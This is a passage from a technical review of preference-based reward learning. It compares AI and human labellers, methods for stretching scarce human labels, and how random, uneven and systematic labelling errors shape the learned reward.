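The bias is hard to spot. In tests by Li and colleagues, judges did no better than guessing at identifying their own student models' responses, although a small classifier identified which of three models had written a response 82% of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove differences in style cut the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so judges seem to favour familiar phrasing and rhythm. The bias was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger for writing and programming. Using a different judge from the same company does not fully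 remove the bias, since models closely related to the original judges also favoured the student models, with a score of 8.9%.

Human judges can have the same bias. In AlpacaFarm, a few months before Lee's study, the policy trained on human labels had a win rate five points higher than the one trained on GPT-4's labels. But Dubois and colleagues used the same pool of 16 crowdworkers to label the training data and to judge the finished models, so the policy trained on human labels had learned its judges' tastes, including a preference for long answers. The workers rated this small model slightly above ChatGPT, which had been told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. With 805 test instructions, a five-point gap would also occur by chance about one time in twenty.

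By contrast, the raters in Lee's study had not supplied the training labels, which OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier. That may be one reason why policies trained on human labels outperformed those trained on AI labels in one study and tied with them in the other, although the studies also used different models and tasks.

The way judges are asked to evaluate responses can affect which policy looks better. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people and AI labellers either scored responses one at a time or compared them in pairs. The scores contradicted the comparisons on 60% of pairs, for both people and AI, and the choice of method strongly affected how good the trained models appeared to be. A fair comparison of AI and human labels therefore needs judges who supplied neither set of labels, and should preferably collect their judgements in more than one way.

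### Specialist work, reasoning and long tasks

Newer models are far better judges than PaLM 2, so AI labels have probably improved relative to human ones since 2023. But few researchers have repeated the full comparison. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, still relies on Lee's study when it describes the two as comparable. Most evidence on harder tasks is about how well models judge, not about the policies trained on their labels.

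In medicine, how closely AI judgements match specialists' depends on the model. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared answers to questions that clinicians had asked at work, and leading language models then judged the same pairs under the same conditions. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. Their ratings also showed more extreme differences between systems. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ratings had an average rank correlation of −0.2 with the specialists' ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A policy trained on such labels would probably learn to write like GPT-5.5, and an evaluation that used GPT-5.5 as the judge would then show an improvement.

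A panel of judges can reveal such favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models from four companies each answered 620 clinical questions and then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Researchers could use the same method to compare policies trained on different labels.

Experts may be more useful for setting the grading criteria than for judging every pair. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) used the policy to grade responses against rubrics, and found that rubrics written by experts made training significantly more effective. The grades are AI labels in that no person sees the responses, but they still depend on human judgement. Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased labeller could cause serious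 harm.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) has the right design for testing labels on expert work. It trained the same model twice on clinical calculations, changing only the labels. One run used a benchmark's original answers, which language models had helped to produce, and the other used answers recomputed under doctors' supervision. However, the labels are reference answers rather than preferences, and the test also uses the recomputed answers, which favours the second run if the two sets differ for any reason besides accuracy.

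In mathematics and much of programming, a program can check the result, so developers have less need for preference labels from either source, though they still need them for qualities such as the clarity of a proof. There seems to be no published experiment comparing matching policies trained on human and AI labels for agents that work on a task for hours. Such an experiment would be expensive, because a person might need an hour to judge each pair, and the AI labeller would have to find the decisive mistake in a very long record. The tie Lee reported between the two kinds of policy on two-sentence summaries is poor evidence of how well either labeller would judge such long tasks.

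### Robots trained on labels from vision-language models

In robot control, researchers can often avoid the problem of biased judges by checking whether the robot completed the task. By this measure, AI labels have become much more useful. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their method on six simulated tasks for a robot arm. Policies trained with it succeeded about 88% of the time, compared with about 65% for RL-VLM-F, the earlier method that compares still images. The largest difference was in opening a drawer, where the success rates were 87% and 11%.

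Much of the improvement came from using the labeller more carefully. With the earlier prompt, the model often favoured the second of two clips and attributed details of one clip to the other. Wu and colleagues had it describe each clip separately before comparing them. They also trained a small network to predict which pairs the model could tell apart, so that they made fewer queries about pairs it would refuse to label. The model also wrote a rough reward function for the early stages of training, so that the robot soon produced attempts worth comparing. The improvement was therefore not due to the labels alone, although a method that relied entirely on model-written reward functions succeeded only 46% of the time.

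Small models are less reliable. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested small vision-language models by showing them each pair of images in both orders, so an unbiased labeller would choose the second image about half the time. On four robot-arm tasks, at least 80% of the labels favoured the second image. The labels were still better than chance on most tasks, and they sped up learning because of how the method used them. The method keeps the task's own reward for success and adds a bonus when the robot moves to a situation that the model learned from the labels scores higher. Moving back brings an equal penalty, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth. Even with poor labels, the policies did no worse than those trained on the reward for success alone, while policies trained with RL-VLM-F, which lacks this safeguard, sometimes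 did worse.

These experiments compare ways of using AI labels with one another, so none of them shows that AI labels match human ones. Methods for collecting human labels are also improving. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue that a single overall preference is ambiguous on a long task, since one attempt at laying a table may be faster and the other more careful. They let people name the qualities that mattered and compare two attempts on each. On six tasks, including folding shorts and laying a table with a real robot, this raised success by 38 percentage points over methods that used a single overall preference or only a reward for success. An AI labeller that matched people's overall preferences would therefore still fall short of what people can teach a robot by comparing attempts on separate qualities.

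## Stretching a small set of human labels

A developer who has no suitable outside labeller, or doesn't trust one, can try to get more out of the human labels they can afford. They can ask more informative questions, and ask people for reasons as well as choices. They can also use a program to generate extra labels from demonstrations or from the reward model's own predictions. These methods differ in what they add, because a label that a program derives from earlier answers contains no new human judgement about the intended goal.

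### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Once a reward model has learned the basics, many pairs are not worth labelling. If the model predicts with 99% confidence that a person will prefer the first segment, the person's answer will rarely improve it. Ensemble disagreement sampling, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, instead selects pairs on which several reward models disagree. They trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, and each model predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first segment of each candidate pair. The system then sent people the pairs whose three predictions had the highest variance and retrained the models on their answers.

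Suppose the three models make these predictions for three pairs:

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first segment wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 | 0.0003 |
| C | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.107 |

The system would choose pair C. The models all predict a clear winner for A and a near tie for B, so a person's answer on B would be close to random. Their predictions for C conflict, so a person's answer will support some of them over the others. Each label collected this way is a new human judgement, and the reward models affect only which pairs people see.

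The method has often failed to beat random choice. Christiano and colleagues found this on some of their tasks in tests with oracle labels. Ibarz and colleagues found it in Atari games, where the ensemble also slowed down the reward model's updates.

One possible reason is that the selected pairs often show behaviour the current policy rarely produces, as *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports. For example, a label comparing two ways of flailing on the ground is of little use to a robot that has since learned to walk. Choosing segments from the policy's most recent behaviour instead led to significantly better policies.

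An ensemble also needs enough labels for its disagreement to be a useful measure of uncertainty. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested this on fixed recordings of a simulated running robot. Disagreement sampling beat random choice whether training began with 25, 50 or 100 labels, but its lead was largest at 50. With 25 labels the ensemble was probably too poorly trained to estimate uncertainty, and 100 were enough to train a good reward model without special selection.

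Statisticians have more exact rules for choosing the next question in an experiment. Liu and colleagues point out that these rules often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how accurate these are for deep networks. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a new rule with a guarantee, adapted to the difficulty of the problem, on the number of labels needed. It reports that the rule consistently improved on earlier methods.

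### Selecting pairs of language model responses

The largest reported gain comes from Asghari and colleagues (March 2026). Their policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, which can form 120 pairs. A hundred small networks, attached to one large reward model, predict the winner of each pair, and the system requests a label for the pair on which their predictions vary most. For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral".

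Selecting which pairs of responses to label accounts for only part of the algorithm's tenfold gain in label efficiency over a standard method. The standard method collected all its responses from the starting policy, while the new algorithm updated the policy after every 64 prompts, so the comparisons always concerned the policy's current behaviour. The team also changed the training signal to prevent the collapse that had affected earlier algorithms of this type. A version with both changes but randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the standard method, and selecting the pairs improved the results further.

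All the choices came from a simulator, so the gain may not carry over to people. The projected thousandfold gain is extrapolated from fitted curves. The team reports that earlier methods had shown gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting which pairs to label. The experiments used four models of up to seven billion parameters, trained with a version of DPO that collects new labels during training. Selected pairs did not consistently improve win rate over random ones, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

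The two studies chose pairs by different rules, which may explain part of the conflict. Oh and colleagues first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, and then, among those, the pairs with the largest gap between the rewards implied by the policy's own probabilities. But a large gap means that the policy already strongly favours one response, so the label will often only confirm that preference. Asghari and colleagues instead chose pairs on which their networks disagreed.

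Selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When Oh and colleagues trained it to be harmless using random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one of the AI judges, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, its accuracy hardly changed. AI judges supplied both the labels and the evaluations in this study, so it's still unclear whether selection would help with human labels. If each label took a person several minutes, the extra computing time would matter less, provided that selection led to a better policy.

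Uncertainty alone can also be a poor basis for choosing which responses to compare, since a reward model may be most uncertain about two responses that are both bad. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) therefore starts with a response that the reward model rates highly. It chooses the second response by a weighted mix of how good that response looks and how uncertain the model is about the outcome of the comparison. On a mathematical test problem with two variables, an equal mix needed fewer comparisons than either criterion alone. The problem has a known best answer and is far simpler than judging text.

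### Labels from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues also generated labels from recordings of an expert playing several episodes of each game. The agent first learned to imitate the expert, and the system then cut 500 pairs of clips from the agent's attempts for labelling. A program matched each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip of the expert's play and recorded the expert's as better. This added 1,000 labels, which people would have taken 80 minutes to provide at the team's assumed rate of 750 per hour. The expert's recordings of the detective game Private Eye last only about 12 minutes.

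The extra labels raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to explore a lot before it earns any points. In Private Eye, training on preferences without the extra labels did much worse than imitating the expert. The labels made no significant difference in most other games, but they lowered the score in Breakout.

The expert averaged only 38 points at Breakout, while agents that learned from oracle labels without demonstrations scored about 100. None of the recordings shows the expert sending the ball behind the wall of blocks, which is how players get high scores, so the extra labels rewarded play that lacked this technique. Poor demonstrations may not be the whole explanation, though, because the expert also lost at Pong, by eight points on average, and the extra labels did no significant harm there.

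The demonstrations contain information about what a person wants the agent to do, but the program also treats any moment of the expert's play as better than any moment of the agent's. That assumption is often false for clips of 1.7 seconds, since the expert may be walking down an empty corridor while the agent is picking up a key. It becomes less plausible as the agent improves, and in Pong and Enduro the agent eventually overtook the expert. However, the team applied this labelling rule only to the agent's first attempts. They also tested it only in combination with oracle labels, so these results don't show how well it works with human labels.

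### Letting the reward model label new pairs

An agent in training produces an almost unlimited supply of unlabelled pairs of segments. Pseudo-labelling uses the reward model to predict which segment in a pair a person would prefer, then trains the model on that prediction as if a person had given it.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added pseudo-labels to PEBBLE, the algorithm that reuses an agent's past experience. For each unlabelled pair, the reward model computes the probability that each segment would win. Call the larger of the two $\hat P_{\max}$. The system keeps the pseudo-label only if this probability exceeds a threshold, τ, and trains the reward model to reduce

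$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average}\Big( \mathbb{1}\big[\hat P_{\max} > \tau\big] \cdot \big(-\log \hat P_{\max}\big) \Big)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the labelled pairs. The average is over unlabelled pairs, and the factor $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the pair passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The constant λ, which was 1 in most of the experiments, sets the weight of the pseudo-labels.

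Park and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the summed rewards of the two segments must then differ by at least 4.6 or 6.9, respectively. If the sums were 2 and 1, the formula would give the higher-scoring segment a 73% chance of being preferred, far below either threshold. Lowering τ to 0.95 gave worse results on a walking task.

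A pair of segments that the reward model already predicts with 99% confidence has a loss of only 0.01, so its pseudo-label can't change the model much by itself. SURF makes the prediction harder by cropping the segments. It assigns the pseudo-label using segments of 60 steps, then cuts both to the same random length of between 45 and 55 steps, starting at different points. The reward model is trained to predict the same label from the shorter segments. SURF also crops the segments that the labeller has judged. On the walking task, with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved the policy, and using both worked best.

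In a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 labels to match a policy trained directly on the benchmark's reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. With equal numbers of labels, SURF beat PEBBLE on all six robot-arm tasks tested. On the walking task, the improvement was greatest with 50 or 100 labels. But an oracle supplied the labels in all these experiments. If people had supplied them, some would have been wrong, and a reward model trained partly on those errors would have generated the pseudo-labels.

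A pseudo-label adds no new information about the intended goal, because it only extrapolates from the answers people have already given. Cropping assumes that a person would make the same choice if up to a quarter of each clip were removed. This is usually reasonable, but not if the robot falls over in the part that was cut.

### When the reward model confirms its own mistakes

Suppose people want a robot to walk upright, but in every pair they have labelled so far, the upright robot was also the faster one. The reward model may learn to reward speed. Now suppose a new pair shows one robot sliding quickly on its back and another walking slowly. If the model gives the sliding robot a 99.5% chance of being preferred, the wrong label passes the threshold, and training on it makes the model more confident about the next sliding robot. The threshold removes only pairs on which the model is unsure,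 so confident mistakes stay in the training data.

Machine-learning researchers call this confirmation bias. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), a study of the problem in machine learning generally, found that it arises mostly early in training and gets worse as labels become scarcer. Developers who use pseudo-labels because they have few human labels are therefore the most exposed to it.

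Researchers have tried several safeguards. *LEASE* (2024) trains several reward models and keeps a pseudo-label only if their average confidence is high and they disagree little. This catches errors that only one model makes, but it wouldn't catch the preference for sliding robots if all the models had learned from the same misleading labels. *PerSPL* (2026) trains first on labelled comparisons alone, then adds pseudo-labels, which it replaces after each round. It adjusts its confidence estimates using only the labelled comparisons. It restarts the reward model from random settings each round, so errors can pass to the next round only through the labels.

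Using every pseudo-label doesn't solve the problem either. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) warns that a model trained on all of its own predictions performs no differently from before. Ibarz and colleagues tried a related way of learning from unlabelled clips in Atari games, but it brought little improvement and made training less stable. They could not tell whether the technique was unsuited to the games' images or to learning rewards in general.

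Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) show in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* that pseudo-labels can also apply to single responses from a language model. Their method uses the labelled pairs to estimate the reward level that best separates winning responses from losing ones. It then treats unlabelled responses above that level as winners and those below it as losers. Training relies on the labelled pairs at first and gives the pseudo-labels more weight over time. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way with 1% of UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, consistently beat models trained with other methods on 10% of it.

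The unpaired responses can add information, for example if experts wrote them as answers for a model to imitate, but their labels are still extrapolated from the human ones. In this method, the reward is the policy's average log-probability per token, so a response tends to count as a winner if the policy already gives it a high probability. The paper warns that an imperfectly trained model that labels its own data can spread its biases, and the same risk applies here.

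### Asking for more than a choice

A comparison records which behaviour somebody preferred but not why. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne and colleagues addressed this by having people compare attempts on separate qualities. Asking once for a list of features that matter in the task takes less human effort. In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2022) tested this on a grid of 64 squares, where an agent had to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-right one. The list contained eight features, such as whether the agent was at the left edge. Two extra networks estimated which situations mattered most, and the reward model had to take these estimates into account.

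This cut the number of labels needed from 96 to 40, with a simulated labeller that made no errors. The list supplied the new information, while the networks extrapolated the estimates of importance. One of the eight statements was that the agent was in the bottom-right corner, which was the goal itself, so the list revealed a good deal about the task. People would find it much harder to write such a list for a task like folding clothes.

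In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people compare 350 pairs of routes that a simulated off-road robot took around obstacles, and tick reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. Both predictions use the model's first layer, so the reasons can influence which features of a route it picks up.

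The team then trained policies on the task's own reward plus the learned one, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2. It also tested a smoothing penalty, which discourages large rewards and abrupt changes from one step to the next and requires no extra human input. Three annotators compared the resulting routes without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.1 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.2 |
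|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Choices and smoothing | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| Choices, reasons and smoothing | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

Reasons clearly helped compared with using choices alone. But smoothing helped at least as much, and adding reasons to smoothing made little difference to the annotators' preferences. The robot did keep furthest from obstacles when the reward model used both.

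The reasons people tick add new information about the intended goal, while the smoothing penalty only assumes that a sensible reward changes gradually. In this task, the penalty helped about as much as the reasons did. Reasons might help more where people's choices depend on things that a smooth reward doesn't capture. Ticking reasons also takes time, and the experiment didn't test whether comparing more routes would have been a better use of it.

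## How labelling errors become errors in the learned reward

Even with better questions and extra pseudo-labels, some labels are still wrong. The harm a wrong label does depends on where the mistake came from and whether other labels repeat it.

### Three gaps between the goal and the reward

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that gives correct tax advice, and an AI model, rather than people, labels the training pairs. Errors can enter at three points between what the company wants and what the reward model learns.

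| Gap | Example | Effect of more proxy labels |
|---|---|---|
| From the goal to the human label | A person can't check the deadlines in two answers and picks the more confident answer, which is wrong | None |
| From the human label to the proxy label | The AI labeller picks a long answer where a person would pick the short one | Random mistakes average out, but repeated ones stay |
| From the proxy label to the reward | The labels cover few questions about inheritance tax, so the reward model scores those answers badly | The gap shrinks, provided that the formula linking labels to rewards suits the labeller |

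Asking more people to compare each pair of answers reduces careless mistakes in the labels. But if none of them can check a fact that the comparison depends on, such as a deadline, fifty people may choose the wrong answer just as one person would.

In experiments with an oracle, the only gap is between the labels and the learned reward, because the benchmark's reward is both the goal and the source of the labels. Success with an oracle is therefore no evidence that the other two gaps are small.

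Tests rarely expose the gap between the goal and the human label. Researchers usually judge a reward model by the policy it produces, and they judge the policy by human approval. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is also the training signal, so failures in training and evaluation tend to coincide. A chatbot that has learned to state wrong deadlines confidently would pass, because the evaluators can't check the deadlines either.

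### Random mistakes

Suppose a labeller reverses a share $e$ of its labels, whatever the pair. If $P$ is the probability of preferring the first response without these mistakes, the probability in the actual labels is

$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)\,P + e\,(1-P) = e + (1-2e)\,P$$

If the true reward gap is 1, $P$ is 73%, and with an error rate $e$ of 0.1 the first response wins 68.5% of the labels. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this back into a gap of $\log(0.685/0.315)$, or about 0.78. The reward model underestimates the gap by about a fifth but still ranks the responses correctly. The ranking stays correct for any error rate below one half, because the observed probability stays above 50% whenever $P$ does.

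Larger gaps shrink more. A true gap of 3 becomes 1.83, and no gap can appear larger than 2.2, because even the worst response is preferred in a tenth of the labels. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers, which partly corrects this because it amounts to assuming that 5% of labels are reversed.

The same factor appears in a neighbouring field, where automatic checkers mark a language model's answers right or wrong and the marks serve as rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such checkers. The training signal is multiplied by 1 minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections, which is $1-2e$ when both rates equal $e$. In one of these studies, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 5% to 72% on a test despite reversed rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, compared with 76% when every reward was correct.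 But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, so the formula does not predict how label errors will affect every model.

Reward models trained on preference labels can also remain fairly accurate despite many random mistakes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced different shares of the training labels with random ones and tested the reward models on a standard benchmark. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half, 72% with three-quarters and 53% with all of them, compared with 50% for guessing. As the random share rose from a quarter to three-quarters, accuracy fell more on difficult chat pairs (from 68% to 55%) than on ordinary ones (from 93% to 87%).

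The formula describes what happens with unlimited labels, and mistakes cancel out only when there are enough labels. This may explain the apparent conflict with B-Pref, in which Lee and colleagues found that reversing one label in ten seriously harmed the performance of simulated robots. For close pairs, the number of labels needed for the same precision grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$. That is 1.6 times as many labels if 10% are wrong, 4 times as many if 25% are, and 25 times as many if 40% are.

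*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. At that rate, a developer would need about 20 times as many labels as it would with error-free labels. But this estimate depends on what counts as the right answer, and some of the apparent mistakes may be differences of opinion.

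Random mistakes also do more harm when the events that matter are rare. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the contractors' mistakes did the most harm in Montezuma's Revenge, possibly because rewards in that game are so rare that many pairs show two clips without any, and the right label is a tie.

Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 pairs contain a reward, and that a labeller gets a tenth of all pairs wrong. On those 20 pairs, the labeller gives 18 correct preferences and 2 reversed ones. The other 980 pairs are all ties, but the labeller expresses a preference on 98 of them. As a result, 100 of the 118 preferences are wrong, although the overall error rate is only 10%.

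### Mistakes that fall unevenly

The calculation with $e$ used the same error rate for every pair. If the rate varies, the learned order can be wrong even when most labels on every pair are right.

Suppose answer A is better than B, B is better than C, and a perfect labeller would always choose the better answer. A is technical, so real labellers make mistakes on 40% of the comparisons that involve it, but on only 5% of those between B and C. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of the time against A and 95% of the time against C, which averages 67.5%. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their share of wins, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The reward model will therefore rank B above A, no matter how many labels it is trained on.

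Uneven mistakes can also be less harmful than random ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* used a small vision-language model to label images for CartPole, where the policy must keep a pole upright. The model's labels contradicted the benchmark on 46% of pairs, but the policy still learned, with a return of −201 (higher is better). When the researchers reversed labels at random at the same rate, the policy failed, with a return of −2,237. Most of the vision-language model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, and confusing two almost equally upright poles hardly changes the reward.

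This advantage did not hold for a larger model, which was wrong on only 7% of pairs. Its policy had a return of −158, compared with −22 for random reversals at that rate. The larger model's result comes from a single run, so it may be due to chance.

The reward model is not necessarily uncertain about pairs that look alike. When the same researchers reversed the 30% of labels on which the reward model was least certain, a simulated running robot's return was 182, compared with 473 when they reversed 30% at random. Those labels were presumably the most informative for the reward model. On a walking robot, though, reversing the least certain labels did no more harm than reversing labels at random.

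### Mistakes with a common cause

Suppose response A is worth 1.0 and is 100 words long, while response B is worth 0.6 and is 300 words long. A labeller that judged them by their true worth would prefer A 60% of the time. Now suppose the labeller is biased towards length and adds 0.3 for every 100 words. It scores A at 1.3 and B at 1.5, so it prefers A only 45% of the time.

More labels make the reward model more likely to learn this mistake. With 100 labels on the pair, there is about a 14% chance that most will favour A by luck. With 1,000 labels, the chance is less than 0.1%. Random reversals could produce the same result only if they affected about three-quarters of the labels.

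A reward model predicts labels from the content of the responses, so random errors and biases affect it differently. Nothing in a response predicts a random reversal, so the best the reward model can do is become less confident. But if labellers favour longer responses, the reward model can easily detect length, and rewarding it makes the predictions fit the labels better. The reward model will then apply the same bonus for length to responses that no labeller has seen.

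A small bias is enough to affect the learned reward if it recurs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers biases caused by human raters' state while they work. In its example, such a bias raises the probability of choosing one of two equally good responses from 50% to 53%, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a reward gap of 0.12. If the shift recurs across a class of prompts, the favoured style of response gets that bonus every time, and training the policy can amplify it. The paper also cites evidence from other kinds of machine learning that larger datasets do not reliably prevent such amplification.

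Experiments with automatic checkers support the distinction between random and systematic mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used checkers that consistently misjudged answers with a certain property. Training took longer, stopped improving too early or collapsed, depending on the property and the direction of the mistake. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their wider survey that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. But the evidence is narrow, because nearly all the training studies they reviewed used Qwen models and most of the tasks were mathematical.

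### Why label agreement predicts so little

Label agreement measures how often a labeller is wrong, but not on which pairs or why. Suppose the longer response is better in 90% of a dataset's pairs. A program that always picks the longer response agrees with a perfect judge 90% of the time, but a reward model trained on its labels learns only to reward length. Another labeller judges quality correctly but reverses 20% of its labels at random. It agrees with the perfect judge only 80% of the time, but a reward model trained on enough of its labels ranks the responses correctly.

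An agent can learn a task even when its reward model contradicts many of the training labels. In the driving game Enduro, the score changes continuously, so the oracle of Ibarz and colleagues often labelled pairs of nearly identical clips whose scores differed by a single point. The reward model did not learn these distinctions, and its loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. But it did learn to give crashes low reward, and the agent learned to play well.

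The accuracy of a reward model, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, has the same weakness as label agreement. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and found that reward models with similar accuracy produced different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to stronger language models.

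The choice of test pairs also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained language models with several reward models and found that the reward models' accuracy on a public benchmark was negatively correlated with the quality of the trained models. Accuracy on responses to the training prompts predicted quality much better. A developer should therefore measure agreement on the kind of responses the policy will produce, rather than on a public dataset.

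Large differences in accuracy can still be informative, but smaller ones are less reliable. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another study, however, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate one improved the policy's results by only 0.8 points.

Shared causes of error also limit what developers can gain by combining labellers. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. But according to a study in the same survey, nine leading AI judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Voting doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, and their agreement makes the label look more certain than it is.

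### What comparisons can reveal

Even perfect labels may leave the reward undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions would fit the same unlimited set of comparisons. One of their theorems is surprisingly favourable. The comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment, under three conditions:

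- Labellers compare every possible pair of segments, including segments of different lengths, and do so often enough to reveal the exact probability of each choice.
- They judge a segment by its summed reward.
- They make mistakes exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, with a known rationality constant β.

If a judge makes more mistakes as the difference in reward between two options shrinks, the frequency of its mistakes shows how large that difference is. An oracle's labels reveal less because they are correct whatever the size of the difference.

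The gamble described earlier illustrates the theorem. It is worth taking if a win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9, and an oracle's labels cannot distinguish the two cases. A labeller that follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β at 1 wrongly prefers the safe result, worth 0, to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Unlimited labels would therefore distinguish the two cases, but a few thousand would not. If the labeller also pressed the wrong key once in a hundred comparisons, and the algorithm did not allow for this, those slips would obscure the difference.

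With β at 0.1, the labeller would wrongly prefer the safe result 25% of the time in one case and 29% in the other. About 500 labels would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. The less reliable labeller would be more useful here, but only because its mistakes follow a known formula.

Ibarz and colleagues encountered this problem in the submarine game Seaquest, where the oracle's labels did not convey how much more the agent earns by bringing rescued divers to the surface than by shooting enemies. A reward model can learn such differences only from pairs that happen to link the two events through rewards of intermediate size.

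The condition about different lengths also matters, because in practice labellers usually compare clips of equal length. Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit. Adding 2 points to every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but the robot now earns 1 point per step and does best by never leaving. Knox and colleagues prove that summed-reward labels can fail to identify the right reward when attempts may differ in length. If every attempt lasts the same number of steps, the added points don't change which policy is best.

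Labellers also differ in how consistent they are. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a separate β, and warn that ignoring these differences can bias the reward. Suppose a careful annotator with a β of 3 labels mathematics answers, and a careless one with a β of 0.5 labels poems. When the true difference in reward is 1, the careful annotator picks the better answer 95% of the time and the careless one picks the better poem 62% of the time. A reward model fitted with a β of 1 for both will learn differences of 3 and 0.5, and so will reward an improvement in mathematics six times as much as an equal improvement in poetry.

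When a language model serves as the proxy labeller, the probabilities in its soft labels reflect its own uncertainty, which may not match how often people would choose each response.

### Labellers with different standards

People can also disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. This may be who the labeller was, what instructions they followed or what they knew about the situation.

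In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, which is US financial aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the labellers come from high-income families and find this information slightly annoying, so they value an answer that includes it at −1 relative to one that leaves it out. The other 20% need the information and value it at 10. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the answer without it gets a reward 1.4 higher.

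The general result is the ranking by share of wins that also explained the case of the technical answer. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of labels that prefer response $a$ to response $b$, averaged over all labellers. The learned reward ranks responses by

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

where $n$ is the number of responses. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many rivals each voter places below them. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score. The rule counts how many people prefer a response, but takes little account of how strongly they do.

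This often does no harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned order matches the order of average values if differences in people's tastes add the same kind of random variation to each response independently. The grant example breaks this condition because people disagree much more about one answer than about the other.

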